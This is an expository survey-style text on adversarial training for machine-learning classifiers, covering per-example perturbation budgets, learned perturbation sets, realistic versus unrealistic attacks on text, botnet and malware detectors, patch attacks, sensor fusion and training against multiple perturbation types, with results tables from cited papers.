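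A method that shrinks the budgets of hard examples may improve average results by sacrificing robustness on those examples. Plausibly, when the model does badly on an example, the example's budget shrinks, the model trains less on resisting changes to it, and the next attack succeeds as well. Balaji and colleagues saw something similar at the start of training, when a new network misclassifies almost everything and budgets shrink rapidly, so they begin with several passes over the training data at a fixed budget. Without this warm-up, their ResNet-18 had higher clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 (89.62%) but lower robust accuracy (38.08%).

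Testing all models at the same budgets reveals part of the disadvantage of training with per-example budgets. Balaji and colleagues ran this test on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, using attacks that push each image towards a randomly chosen wrong label. The table gives the percentage accuracy of their ResNet-50 networks.

| Training method | Clean | 4/255 | 8/255 | 12/255 | 16/255 |
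|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed budget of 16/255 | 50.99 | 50.89 | 49.11 | 44.71 | 35.82 |
| A budget for each image | 62.71 | 61.52 | 54.63 | 39.90 | 22.72 |

A comparison that stopped at 8/255 would show only improvements from per-image budgets, but at 16/255 they score 13 points lower. Averages over several budgets can mislead in the same way, because which method scores higher can depend on the budgets chosen.

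Even robust accuracy at a fixed test budget does not show which examples lost protection. Suppose 20 of 100 test examples are hard. One method defends 8 of these and 42 of the other 80, while a second defends 1 and 51. The second method has higher robust accuracy overall, 52% compared with 50%, but only 5% on the hard examples, compared with 40%. Wang and colleagues found that overall robustness barely changed, but the near-boundary examples may have been undefended all along, or gains elsewhere may have hidden their losses.

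Separate scores for hard and easy examples would settle the question. Evaluators should use a model outside the comparison to select the hard examples, because each method's budgets would select different ones. They should also report clean accuracy for each group, since an example that the model misclassifies without any perturbation also counts as a robust failure.

The best example-level evidence goes against the objection. Ding and colleagues measured the $\ell_2$ margins of 500 CIFAR-10 training images. After training at a fixed budget of 2.5, 37.8% of the images had margins below 0.05, compared with 20.4% after max-margin training, so in this case the fixed budget left more hard examples with little or no margin. The result applies only to training images and to one method, which is designed to increase small margins. Methods that only reduce the budget for hard examples may still leave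 them with small margins.

Whether lost protection matters also depends on why an example is hard. If a small change alters the correct label, the model's prediction should change too. Balaji and colleagues judged that many of the images with small budgets looked ambiguous, and that changes of 16/255 turned them into a visibly different class. A labelling study like the one on altered MNIST digits would show how often such changes alter the correct label.

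### Budgets for models that predict a number

The four algorithms all depend on whether an attack changes the predicted class, and a model that predicts glucose or remaining engine life has no classes. One substitute is a tolerance $t$, the largest acceptable error. The margin then becomes the smallest change that pushes the error up to $t$. For a linear model, the formula for the worst-case error gives it exactly, as long as the current error is below $t$:

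$$d_i = \frac{t - |y_i - x_i^\top \beta|}{\|\beta\|_q}$$

If the absolute weights add up to 5 and the tolerance is 3, an example with a current error of 2 has an $\ell_\infty$ margin of 0.2, and an example with an error of 2.9 has a margin of 0.02. The weights and tolerance are the same for every example, so the margin depends only on the current error, and the worst-predicted examples get the smallest budgets. If a glucose model predicts dangerous lows badly because they are rare in its training data, this rule would give them the least protection. A tolerance that varies by example could reduce the problem, since an error of 20 hours may be harmless for an engine with 132 hours left but serious for one with 25.

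Early stopping carries over in the same way, and the search ends once the error exceeds the tolerance. Randomly drawn budgets need no tolerance, because the method never checks whether an attack succeeded.

The original reason for smaller budgets, that the balls around images of different classes can overlap, also has a counterpart in regression. If the balls around two examples share a point, the model must give one prediction there, and no prediction can be within $t$ of both correct outputs if these differ by more than $2t$. Avoiding such conflicts requires

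$$\epsilon_i + \epsilon_j < \|x_i - x_j\| \quad \text{whenever} \quad |y_i - y_j| > 2t$$

The two patients described earlier have glucose readings of 90 and 190. If their other inputs are identical, budgets of 50 make their balls meet at 140, where the model has to compromise. Smaller budgets remove this conflict from training, but an attacker can still change the first patient's reading to 190, and then the model can detect the false reading only from the other inputs.

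## Learning the set from data

A designer can write down the highest and lowest values that a sensor could plausibly report, but nobody has a formula that turns a photograph of a dry street into the same street in snow. Examples of such changes are easier to find, and with enough of them a generative model (a network that produces new data) can learn to make similar changes to other inputs. The perturbation set is then everything the model can produce from a given input.

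### A ball of latent codes

Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning Perturbation Sets for Robust Machine Learning*, start from pairs $(x, \tilde{x})$, such as a photograph and a foggy version of it. From these pairs they train a generator $g(z, x)$, which takes the original and a list of numbers $z$, known as a latent code, and returns an altered version. One code might add fog and another might add blur. The perturbation set contains every output whose code lies in a ball:

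$$S(x) = \{\, g(z, x) : \|z\| \le \epsilon \,\}$$

The norm ball now limits the code instead of the pixels, so a small change to the code can alter the whole image.

The generator is the decoder of a conditional variational autoencoder, which has three networks. The encoder takes both images of a pair and outputs a range of codes that could describe the change. The decoder rebuilds the altered image from the original and one of these codes. The prior takes only the original and outputs the range of codes that are likely for it. Training penalises poor reconstructions and any mismatch between the encoder's range and the prior's. The second penalty is needed because an attack starts with only the original image, so it has to search the prior's range.

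Wong and Kolter measure how far a code lies from the centre of the prior's range, in units of the prior's spread. They set the radius $\epsilon$ to the largest distance among pairs held out from training. Locus Lab, Kolter's research group, gives a small example with one photograph of a frog and 12 corrupted copies. The farthest copy's code lies 10.6 from the centre, so the lab sets the radius at 11. A smaller radius would leave out some corruptions, while a larger one could admit images unlike any of them. Wong and Kolter prefer a radius that is too large to one that is too small, because a threat model that is too narrow misses real dangers.

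PGD then works as before, except that each step changes the code. The gradient passes back through the classifier and the generator, and the projection shortens any code longer than $\epsilon$ to length $\epsilon$. This projection takes no more computation than projecting onto an ordinary $\ell_2$ ball, even though the resulting set of images may be impossible to describe explicitly. Researchers similarly train language models against perturbations of their internal activations rather than the raw input.

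### Testing a learned set

Wong and Kolter turn their two criteria, coverage of observed variations and realism on average, into measurements. For the first, they search the ball for the code that best reproduces a real altered image:

$$\min_{\|z\| \le \epsilon} d\big(g(z, x), \tilde{x}\big)$$

Here $d$ is the mean squared difference between pixel values. To measure the second error, Wong and Kolter draw codes at random and average $d$ over the resulting outputs. On corrupted CIFAR-10 test images, the best match had an error of about 0.005, and random outputs averaged 0.029. Wong and Kolter also prove that good performance on the autoencoder's training objective puts an upper bound on both errors.

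These tests do not rule out implausible outputs, because the average error can be low even when a few outputs are very bad. Wong and Kolter illustrate this with an error function that is zero except at a narrow spike. If the spike is 10 high and 0.02 wide at its base, a code drawn from a standard normal distribution lands on it less than 1% of the time, and the average error is about 0.04. PGD could still find the spike, because it searches for codes that raise the classifier's loss, and a badly distorted image may raise it.

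In the CIFAR-10 set, a search for the output farthest from the real corrupted image found an average error of 0.17, about six times the error of random outputs. Some of this distance is legitimate, since a foggy image differs greatly from a blurred one. The error therefore doesn't measure how many outputs are implausible, and someone still has to look at them to judge that.

### Results on corruptions and lighting

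For CIFAR-10, Wong and Kolter used 12 kinds of corruption, including snow, fog, blur and JPEG compression, all produced by software at the highest severity. They tested classifiers on these corruptions, on three kinds absent from training, and on attacks through the generator. The attack radii of 3.9 and 10.2 cover half and three quarters of the codes of real corruptions, respectively. The table gives accuracy in percent.

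| Training data | Clean | Same corruptions | New corruptions | Attack, radius 3.9 | Attack, radius 10.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 95.2 | 67.0 | 68.1 | 17.8 | 10.1 |
| Worst images in an $\ell_\infty$ ball | 89.7 | 71.2 | 80.3 | 50.7 | 23.6 |
| The corrupted images themselves | 90.6 | 87.7 | 85.0 | 37.2 | 17.8 |
| Random outputs of the generator | 94.5 | 90.5 | 89.6 | 63.3 | 43.4 |
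| Worst outputs of the generator | 94.6 | 90.3 | 89.9 | 66.1 | 55.6 |

Most of the benefit came from using the generator, however its outputs were chosen. On the corrupted test images, training on its worst outputs was no better than training on random ones. Training on the worst outputs clearly helped only at the larger attack radius. The attack results favour both methods because the attacks use the same generator as the training.

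The radius is also hard to interpret. A ball of radius 5 contains all the defocus blur, motion blur and JPEG compression but leaves out snow, frost and fog. A score of 66.1% at radius 3.9 is therefore weak evidence of accuracy in snow.

The second experiment used photographs of about a thousand real scenes, each under 25 lighting conditions. The model had to label every pixel with its material, such as fabric or plastic. Training on the photographs gave 45.2% accuracy on test photographs, compared with 41.7% for adversarial training with the generator. Under the worst lighting the generator could produce, training on the photographs gave 27.1% and adversarial training gave 35.4%. So when the variation was physical instead of software effects, adversarial training with the learned set lowered accuracy on real images by 3.5 points and improved robustness mainly against the generator's own outputs.

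### Models of natural variation

Pairs are often hard to collect, because a camera seldom records the same scene with and without snow. Robey, Hassani and Pappas (2020), in *Model-Based Robust Deep Learning*, avoid the need for them by learning from unlabelled collections of images, for example one in sunshine and one in snow. Their model of natural variation, $G(x, \delta)$, changes an input $x$ according to a setting $\delta$. For rotation and other changes with a known formula, the formula itself can serve as $G$. Training then minimises the loss at the worst setting:

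$$\min_{\theta} \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \; \max_{\delta \in \Delta} L\big(\theta, G(x_i, \delta), y_i\big)$$

Three methods approximate the maximum. The one needing the least compute draws one random setting per image, another draws several and keeps the one with the highest loss, and the third runs PGD on $\delta$. On ImageNet-C, a set of ImageNet photographs with added corruptions, the reported improvements over earlier classifiers are up to 30 percentage points.

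*From Snow to Rain* (Martínez-Martínez, Brown and colleagues, 2026) compared the three on small pictures of traffic signs. Training used 19,610 clear images and altered versions of them, and testing used snow and rain at five levels of severity. The table gives average accuracy in percent over five runs at the highest severity. The variation model was also set to that severity during training.

| Training method | Snow | Rain |
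|---|---|---|
| Clear images only | below 70 | 57.9 |
| $\ell_\infty$ ball of 8/255 | below 70 | 54.0 |
| One random setting | 76.1 | 59.2 |
| Worst of 10 random settings | 76.2 | 59.5 |
| PGD on the setting, 10 steps | 75.8 | 62.8 |

Training with the norm ball made the classifier worse in heavy rain than ordinary training did. In snow, a single random setting did as well as the PGD search, which needs ten gradient steps per batch. In heavy rain, the best results came from training at the second-lowest severity, where random settings reached 66.1% and PGD reached 70.2%. This difference was statistically significant, although according to the paper's abstract, random settings cause no significant drop. Milder training may have worked better because the variation model imitates light rain better than heavy rain. Wong and Kolter's first test could check this, given paired images.

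### Preserving the statistics of a dataset

In particle physics, researchers train classifiers on simulated collisions and then apply them to real ones. They first check the simulation by comparing the distribution of each feature, and the correlations between features, with real data. *Shapes are not enough* (Bechtle, Flek and colleagues, 2026) introduces CONSERVAttack, which alters simulated events to mislead a classifier while changing these statistics as little as possible. It uses no generator, and its limits apply to the whole dataset, so a single event can change a lot if the overall statistics stay nearly the same.

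For each feature of each event, the gradient shows which direction raises the classifier's loss. The algorithm proposes changes of several sizes in that direction and chooses the one with the lowest cost:

$$\alpha D_{\mathrm{JS}} + \beta \, \frac{\|C_{\mathrm{adv}} - C_{\mathrm{clean}}\|_F}{\|C_{\mathrm{clean}}\|_F}$$

The first term, the Jensen-Shannon distance, measures how far the feature's histogram has moved. The second measures the relative change in the table of correlations $C$. The coefficients $\alpha$ and $\beta$ weight the two terms. If every proposal exceeds a fixed limit on at least one term, the feature stays unchanged. The algorithm makes ten passes and, by default, stops changing events once they fool the classifier.

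On a dataset for detecting Higgs bosons, with 30 features per event, the attack changed an average of 89% of the classifier's predictions. The change in the correlation table stayed below 0.2. Bechtle and colleagues describe the altered data as consistent within the uncertainty bounds, but they set no threshold for statistical significance and judge the match partly by eye. A stricter check might reject some of these datasets.

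Bechtle and colleagues also used the attack to enlarge a small training set. They cut the Higgs training set from about 150,000 events to 5,000, attacked those events, added the successful attacks and trained a new network from scratch. On clean test events, the area under the ROC curve rose by about one percentage point on average. This area is the probability that the network scores a random signal event above a random background event. The improvement appeared in all ten runs, but they compared the result only with training on the 5,000 events alone, so randomly altered events might have helped as much. They warn that adding attacked events can reduce clean performance when a model already has enough data.

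Adversarial training on the full dataset reduced the share of changed predictions from about 70% to 20%, under attacks computed mostly on separately trained networks. A second network trained to detect altered events did better, with only 5% to 8% of them both escaping detection and changing the prediction. The altered events therefore differ from genuine ones in ways the standard checks miss.

Suppose, for example, that three sensors each read high half the time, and the third reads high exactly when the first two agree. No two sensors are correlated, so a dataset in which all eight combinations of readings are equally common has the same individual distributions and pairwise correlations. Half of its rows are impossible, though, and a hand-written constraint would exclude them.

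### Missing attacks and wrong labels

A generator can learn only from the changes in its training data, but an attacker can make other changes. A generator trained on pairs of true and faulty readings from the recalled glucose sensors described earlier would learn to lower glucose values, while the attacker on the diabetes app raises them. The learned set could contain a close match for every real fault in the data and still exclude the attack.

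The choice of pairs also determines whether the labels are right. If a reference instrument and a faulty sensor measure the same patient's glucose at the same moment, the same label is correct for both readings. If the readings come from different hours, the generator learns real changes in glucose, which need new labels. Unpaired collections carry a similar risk. If one kind of traffic sign is more common in the snowy images than in the sunny ones, the model might learn to change the sign as well as the weather.

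An altered input can look ordinary and still have a misleading label. Bechtle and colleagues show this with a two-feature example in which signal events cluster around the origin and background events form a ring around them. CONSERVAttack moves many background events into the central cluster, where they are hard to tell from signal. The label "background" is correct about where these events came from, but "signal" remains the better prediction for most events there. Training on many of the moved events would push a classifier towards misclassifying genuine signal, and a detector could remove them only by also removing genuine signal.

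### What a certificate over a generator covers

Wong and Kolter also produce certificates, using a method called randomised smoothing. It adds random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to the latent code, classifies the resulting image, repeats this thousands of times and takes the most common class. If at least a share $p$ of the outputs receive that class, no shift of the code shorter than

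$$r = \sigma \, \Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can change the result, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution. With $\sigma = 3.19$ and $p = 0.9$, the certified radius is 4.1. Because $p$ is an estimate from samples, each certificate has a 0.1% chance of being wrong. At this noise level, Wong and Kolter certified 39.4% of CIFAR-10 test images at radius 3.9 and none at 10.2, although the full set has a radius of 28.

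Such a certificate covers only images that the generator produces. A real snowy photograph $\tilde{x}$ differs from its closest match in the set by some remainder $e$:

$$\tilde{x} = g(z, x) + e$$

The certificate covers $g(z, x)$ but not the remainder $e$, and ordinary adversarial examples show that even a small remainder can change a classifier's prediction. The remainders here are not especially small. With pixel values from 0 to 1, a mean squared error of 0.005 over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image corresponds to an $\ell_2$ length of about 3.9, nearly eight times the radius of 0.5 that researchers commonly use for $\ell_2$ attacks. To extend the guarantee to the photograph, the classifier would also need a certificate for a ball of radius about 3.9 around the generator's output.

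Another gap is that the classifier, when in use, receives the snowy photograph without the clean original. This makes no difference for ordinary pixel noise, because adding noise to a shifted image gives the same result as shifting a noisy one. A learned generator may not have this property. If the photograph already contains snow, the generator may add a second layer, and the certificate for the original image does not cover the result.

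Fresh data can support a weaker claim about how often the set fails. If 1,000 new pairs all have a match in the set within a chosen error, we can say with 95% confidence that at most about 0.3% of future variations from the same source lack one. This bound is useful for weather and for sensor faults that recur at a steady rate. It doesn't apply to an attacker, who can choose the rare change that the set leaves out.

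## When the training set and the real attack differ

Realistic attacks can be slow to compute. *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues, 2022) reports that AIMED, an attack that edits a malicious Windows program and runs the result to check that it still works, took about 45 seconds per altered program. PGD, which changes only the numerical features a detector uses, took 0.002 seconds. If training on the fast attack also protected against the slow one, a defender could keep the norm ball and its fast projection without having to work out what a real attacker can do.

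### Text, botnets and malware

Dyrmishi and colleagues tested this idea on three tasks. For each, they trained one model on unrealistic examples and another on an equal number of realistic ones, then ran the realistic attack on both.

The text models classify film reviews, tweets and news stories. The realistic attack, TextFooler, replaces words with synonyms, so "poorly executed comedy" might become "faintly executed comedy". The unrealistic attack, DeepWordBug, changes single letters. A proofreading program caught 87.4% of DeepWordBug's successful attacks but only 7.3% of TextFooler's.

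The botnet models use records of network traffic to detect hijacked computers. The realistic attack, FENCE, changes one feature of the traffic and then adjusts the related features, since sending more packets also means sending more bytes. PGD does not account for these relations, and none of its examples satisfied them.

The real attack on the malware detector is AIMED. Dyrmishi and colleagues trained the detector on examples from PGD and from MoEvA2, a slower search that uses constraints taken from the Windows file format. All of the MoEvA2 examples satisfied those constraints, but a working program with the same feature values may not exist.

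The table gives accuracy in percent under the realistic attack. The unrealistic examples come from DeepWordBug for text and from PGD for the other tasks.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Unrealistic examples | Realistic examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 5.49 | 9.34 | 17.72 |
| Offensive tweets | 11.56 | 19.20 | 43.21 |
| News stories | 16.07 | 17.29 | 26.14 |
| Botnet (Neris) | 0.00 | 100 | 100 |
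| Botnet (Rbot) | 84.85 | 100 | 100 |
| Botnet (Virut) | 70.84 | 100 | 100 |
| Malware | 76.25 | 76.83 | 95.24 |

Training on unrealistic examples gave complete protection in the botnet task, some for text and almost none for malware. Satisfying the known constraints did not help with malware, where training on the MoEvA2 examples left accuracy at 75.75%. Generating four times as many unrealistic examples made no real difference for text or malware.

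The 100% scores cover only botnet traffic, so a detector that flagged all traffic would also score 100%. After PGD training, the area under the ROC curve fell by at most about one percentage point, so the detectors still ranked botnet traffic above normal traffic about as well as before. But this measure does not show how many false alarms they raise.

Training on realistic attacks was more feasible than you would expect from the computing times. Retraining against AIMED took 1,500 altered programs, which one machine could produce in about 19 hours. The larger obstacle is often that nobody has built a realistic attack for the task, and building one takes expert knowledge and a lot of trial and error.

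### When unrealistic examples help

To explain the results, Dyrmishi and colleagues compared how the two kinds of attack change the same input. They used cosine similarity to check whether the changes point in the same direction, with 1 meaning the same direction and 0 meaning perpendicular. They also defined the aggressiveness of an attack as

$$\frac{\|\hat{x} - x\|_2}{\|x^{nn} - x\|_2}$$

where $\hat{x}$ is the altered input and $x^{nn}$ is the nearest real example that the model correctly places in the class the attacker wants. A value of 0.5 means that the attack moved the input half that distance.

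| Dataset | Cosine similarity | Aggressiveness, unrealistic | Aggressiveness, realistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| Offensive tweets | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| Botnet (Neris) | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.49 |
| Botnet (Rbot) | 0.97 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Botnet (Virut) | 0.90 | 0.13 | 0.54 |
| Malware (PGD) | 0.39 | 0.02 | 42.26 |

Malware stands out on both measures. The malware attacks also changed different features. AIMED always altered 266 features, many of them related to the system functions a program imports, while MoEvA2 altered only features that count byte values. In the botnet task, PGD and FENCE both made their largest change to the same feature, the number of bytes sent through port 443.

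These measures do not explain why protection was complete for botnets and only partial for text. Film reviews and the Neris data have almost the same cosine similarity, and the two attacks are closer in aggressiveness on the reviews. Dyrmishi and colleagues attribute the partial protection to coverage, because TextFooler's examples spread over a wider region of the model's internal representation than DeepWordBug's.

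The tasks also differed in model type and training method. The malware detector was a random forest, which has no gradients, so the PGD examples came from a separate neural network. *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification* (Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik, 2019) cites earlier work on malware in which training on norm balls did protect against realistic attacks. The explanation therefore fits three cases reasonably well, but it has not yet been used to predict the result of a fourth.

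### Glasses and stickers

A sticker on a stop sign changes a few pixels a lot, while an $\ell_\infty$ ball lets every pixel change a little. Wu and colleagues tested whether adversarial training with an $\ell_\infty$ ball protects against two sticker-like attacks, simulated on digital images. One adds patterned glasses frames covering 6.5% of the pixels to a photograph of a face, and the other adds stickers to a stop sign.

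The face-recognition network that best resisted the glasses was trained with a budget of 8/255. Its clean accuracy was below 70%, about 20 points lower than the ordinary network's, and strong versions of the attack reduced its accuracy to below 40%. On stop signs, the best adversarially trained network was less than 50% accurate under the stronger attacks. Randomised smoothing with pixel noise reached slightly over 60% accuracy on stop signs but stayed below 20% against the glasses.

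The same networks were much more robust to the norm-ball attacks used in their training. Wu and colleagues therefore blame the mismatch between the perturbation sets rather than a failure of training.

Wu and colleagues' alternative set contains every version of the image with a rectangle of fixed size placed somewhere on it. The attacker chooses the position and can fill the rectangle with any pattern. The rectangle's size is limited because a large object would look suspicious. They report that training on these rectangles made models significantly more robust to the glasses and stickers than training on norm balls did, even though real frames and stickers are not simple rectangles.

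### Cameras and LiDAR

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Sensor Fusion Models*, studied models that detect cars, pedestrians and cyclists using a camera and LiDAR, a sensor that measures distances with a laser. Early fusion combines the two inputs before the network processes them, and late fusion processes them separately first. The attack on sensor $i$ produces

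$$x_i' = x_i + \delta_i \odot m_i, \qquad \|\delta_i\|_\infty \le \epsilon_i$$

where the mask $m_i$ determines which parts of the input can change. In a conventional digital attack, the mask covers the whole input. In the restricted attack, it covers only the boxes around cars, which is closer to what someone could do by altering a car's surface. The training budget was 2/255 for the camera and 0.3 metres for the position of each LiDAR point.

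Accuracy here is mean average precision, a score from 0 to 1 that falls when a detector misses objects or reports false ones. On clean data, early fusion scored 0.361, compared with 0.322 for the camera alone and 0.238 for LiDAR alone. Training the early-fusion model on whole-image attacks lowered its clean score to 0.200. The retrained model was also less robust than the original to attacks inside the car boxes, and to whole-image attacks except at large budgets where every model did badly.

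Wang and colleagues describe the model as too conservative. In one example, a late-fusion model trained this way drew a very large box around a car. The box contained the car but gave little idea of where the car's edges were, which a self-driving car needs to know.

Adversarial training did make late fusion more robust to whole-image attacks, and training on LiDAR attacks made early fusion more robust to attacks on the full LiDAR input. But when the LiDAR attack was confined to car boxes, the original model did better than every adversarially trained one.

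Training on one sensor usually also reduced robustness to attacks on the other. Attacking both sensors during training helped somewhat, and restricting both attacks to car boxes nearly always worked best, even against attacks on the whole input.

The weakness of one-step training described earlier may have contributed to these failures, since Wang and colleagues trained with FGSM from a random start and tested with PGD. But the same training made the camera-only model more robust to small whole-image attacks, so this weakness probably doesn't fully explain the failures.

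### Combining patches with small global changes

Printed clothing can cover most of a person's body, a much larger area than a typical sticker. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *PBCAT*, trained object detectors to resist both, without using any adversarial clothing in training. Their method places a square patch at a random position inside an object's box and divides it into 64 smaller squares. It keeps the half with the largest gradients, where changes affect the loss most, and alters their pixels by up to 64/255. It also changes every pixel in the image by up to 4/255:

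$$x' = x + \delta_p \odot M + \delta_g, \qquad \|\delta_p\|_\infty \le \tfrac{64}{255}, \quad \|\delta_g\|_\infty \le \tfrac{4}{255}$$

Here $\delta_p$ is the change to the patch, $M$ marks the selected squares and $\delta_g$ is the global change. In a square box, the patch is 40% as wide as the box, so the selected squares cover 8% of the box's area.

The table gives the Faster R-CNN detector's average precision, in percent, for detecting people. The two clothing attacks are AdvTexture, which uses a repeating pattern, and AdvCaT, which looks like camouflage.

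| Training method | Patch | AdvTexture | AdvCaT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 37.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| $\ell_\infty$ ball | 56.1 | 30.5 | 39.6 |
| Square patches only | 35.4 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| Patches and global changes, no gradient selection | 72.8 | 24.9 | 19.5 |
| Full PBCAT | 77.6 | 60.2 | 56.4 |

Li and colleagues list the full method's AdvTexture result as 63.3 in some comparisons. Precision on clean images of real people was 95.4%, slightly below the 96.2% with ordinary training.

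Training on patches alone did not help even against the patch attack, whereas training on the norm ball helped against all three attacks. A training set that looks more like the attack is therefore not always better. In a version with 16 squares per patch, doubling the patch width reduced precision under AdvTexture from 50.8% to 24.6%. Li and colleagues suggest that large unrestricted patches destroy too much information about the object, while small global changes cover the whole image and leave it recognisable.

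Protection against unseen attacks also depended on the detector. Under AdvTexture, norm-ball training gave 30.1% precision with the FCOS detector but 0.0% with DN-DETR. PBCAT reached 16.8% with DN-DETR. On FCOS, norm-ball training reduced precision under the patch attack from 53.9% to 29.9%. The clothing tests used computer-generated people, but PBCAT also improved results in four videos of real people in adversarial clothing.

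### Training on several sets at once

PBCAT applies two kinds of change to the same image. A defender can also keep several perturbation sets separate and train on all of them. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, compared two ways of doing this with $K$ sets $S_1, \dots, S_K$. The "max" method attacks each example in every set and trains on the worst result:

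$$\min_\theta \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \max_{k}\; \max_{x' \in S_k(x_i)} L(\theta, x', y_i)$$

The "avg" method trains on the attacks from all the sets:

$$\min_\theta \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^K \; \max_{x' \in S_k(x_i)} L(\theta, x', y_i)$$

Each method has a matching score. Average accuracy is the mean accuracy across the separate attacks. Union accuracy is the share of examples on which the model resists every attack. Suppose two attacks each fool a model on 40 of 100 inputs. The average accuracy is 60%. The union accuracy is also 60% if both attacks succeed on the same inputs, but only 20% if they succeed on entirely different inputs. Union accuracy is the relevant score when an attacker can choose the best attack for each input.

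#### A case where no model resists both attacks

Tramèr and Boneh prove that resisting two sets at once can be impossible, even when resisting either one is easy. In their example, the label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and the input has one strong feature and many weak ones:

$$x_0 = \begin{cases} y & \text{with probability } p_0 \\ -y & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad x_1, \dots, x_d \sim \mathcal{N}(y\eta, 1)$$

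If $d$ is 10,000 and $\eta$ is 0.03, each weak feature barely predicts the label. But their sum averages $+300$ or $-300$, depending on the label, with a standard deviation of 100, so its sign is right 99.9% of the time.

One attacker has an $\ell_\infty$ budget of $2\eta$, or 0.06 per feature. This is enough to reverse the average of every weak feature but barely affects $x_0$, so a model that uses only $x_0$ resists this attacker. The other attacker has an $\ell_1$ budget of 2, which limits the sum of the absolute changes to all features. This attacker can reverse $x_0$ but can move the sum of the weak features by only 2, so a model that uses only that sum resists the attack.

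The theorem states that for any model, the average of the two error rates is at least one half. For the proof, consider an input with label $+1$ after the $\ell_\infty$ attack. Its strong feature points to $+1$ and its weak features point to $-1$. An input with label $-1$ after the $\ell_1$ attack looks exactly the same, so any answer that is right for one is wrong for the other. Let $q$ be the probability that the model answers $+1$ to such inputs, and $r$ the probability that it answers $+1$ when the features point the opposite way. Then

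$$\text{accuracy under } \ell_\infty = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 + q - r), \qquad \text{accuracy under } \ell_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 + r - q)$$

The two accuracies add up to 1, and stronger attacks can only lower them, so their average is at most one half. Union accuracy is never higher than the average, so it is also at most one half, which a model that ignores its input can also reach.

The theorem covers one artificial distribution and two budgets, each chosen to destroy one kind of feature completely, so it does not show that the same choice is necessary on real data. Tramèr and Boneh looked for a milder version of the trade-off in image datasets.

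#### Results on MNIST and CIFAR-10

The MNIST budgets were 0.3 for $\ell_\infty$, 10 for $\ell_1$ and 2 for $\ell_2$. The table gives accuracy in percent under the strongest of several attacks for each norm.

| Training method | Clean | $\ell_\infty$ | $\ell_1$ | $\ell_2$ | Average | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_\infty$ only | 99.1 | 91.1 | 12.1 | 11.3 | 38.2 | 6.8 |
| $\ell_1$ only | 98.9 | 0.0 | 78.5 | 50.6 | 43.0 | 0.0 |
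| $\ell_2$ only | 98.5 | 0.4 | 68.0 | 71.8 | 46.7 | 0.4 |
| All three, avg | 97.3 | 76.7 | 53.9 | 58.3 | 63.0 | 49.9 |
| All three, max | 97.2 | 71.7 | 62.6 | 56.0 | 63.4 | 52.4 |

Training on all three sets greatly improved union accuracy, but it stayed well below the 71.8% possible if one model matched the best result in each column.

Part of the shortfall comes from gradient masking, in which a model's gradients stop being useful to an attack. The network trained only on the $\ell_\infty$ ball learned to ignore pixel values below 0.3. Most MNIST pixels are zero, so raising one slightly doesn't change the loss, and PGD gets no gradient to show which pixels to raise. This network was 78.1% accurate under $\ell_2$ PGD, but 14.0% accurate under an attack that uses only the predicted labels. The networks trained on all three sets also learned to ignore small pixel values, so their training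 attacks missed many of the worst inputs.

The trade-off was smaller on CIFAR-10. Networks trained separately for each attack reached 71.0% accuracy under an $\ell_\infty$ attack of 4/255 and 66.2% under an $\ell_1$ attack. The max method reached 65.7% and 62.5%, with a union accuracy of 61.1%.

The max and avg methods run a full attack for every set, so their cost grows with the number of sets. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) proposes a single attack that considers all the norms at every step:

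$$\delta_p^{(t+1)} = \Pi_{p}\big(\delta^{(t)} + v_p(\delta^{(t)})\big), \qquad \delta^{(t+1)} = \arg\max_{\delta_p^{(t+1)}} L\big(\theta, x + \delta_p^{(t+1)}, y\big)$$

For each norm $p$, the algorithm takes a step $v_p$ in the steepest direction and projects the result onto that norm's ball. It then keeps whichever candidate has the highest loss and starts the next step from there. An attack can therefore switch norms from one step to the next, which separate PGD runs cannot do.

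### Adding defences as new attacks appear

A defender rarely knows every attack before deploying a model, and retraining from scratch for each new one takes a lot of computation. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues, 2025) trains a model on one attack and then updates it briefly whenever another appears. On CIFAR-10, training started with $\ell_2$ attacks, then added StAdv, which distorts the image spatially, followed by $\ell_\infty$ attacks and ReColor, which shifts colours.

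Updating the model on only the newest attack removed most of its robustness to earlier ones. Accuracy under StAdv was 54.5% after the StAdv update but fell to 11.17% after the later $\ell_\infty$ update. After updates on all four attacks, union accuracy (the share of inputs classified correctly under every attack) was 2.49%.

Dai and colleagues add a penalty to the loss, where $h(x)$ stands for the model's raw outputs before it turns them into class probabilities:

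$$\lambda \, \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \max_{x' \in S(x_i)} \|h(x') - h(x_i)\|_2$$

The difference between a model's losses under two attacks is provably limited by how far each attack moves the model's outputs, plus a term for sampling error. This does not guarantee protection against an unknown attack, because nobody can measure how far that attack would move the outputs. But in the experiment, penalizing this movement helped before the model had trained on the other attacks. After training on $\ell_2$ attacks alone, accuracy under StAdv was 48.23% with the penalty and 2.08% without it.

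Later updates combined the penalty with a method that picks one known attack per batch, choosing attacks with higher recent error more often. The table compares the final model with models trained from scratch on all four attacks.

| Training method | Clean | Average | Union | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max, from scratch | 84.30 | 54.18 | 37.44 | 61.09 |
| Avg, from scratch | 87.77 | 54.50 | 30.39 | 51.55 |
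| One random attack per batch, from scratch | 86.32 | 54.27 | 30.76 | 13.15 |
| Continual training with the penalty | 87.62 | 58.85 | 34.92 | 26.86 |

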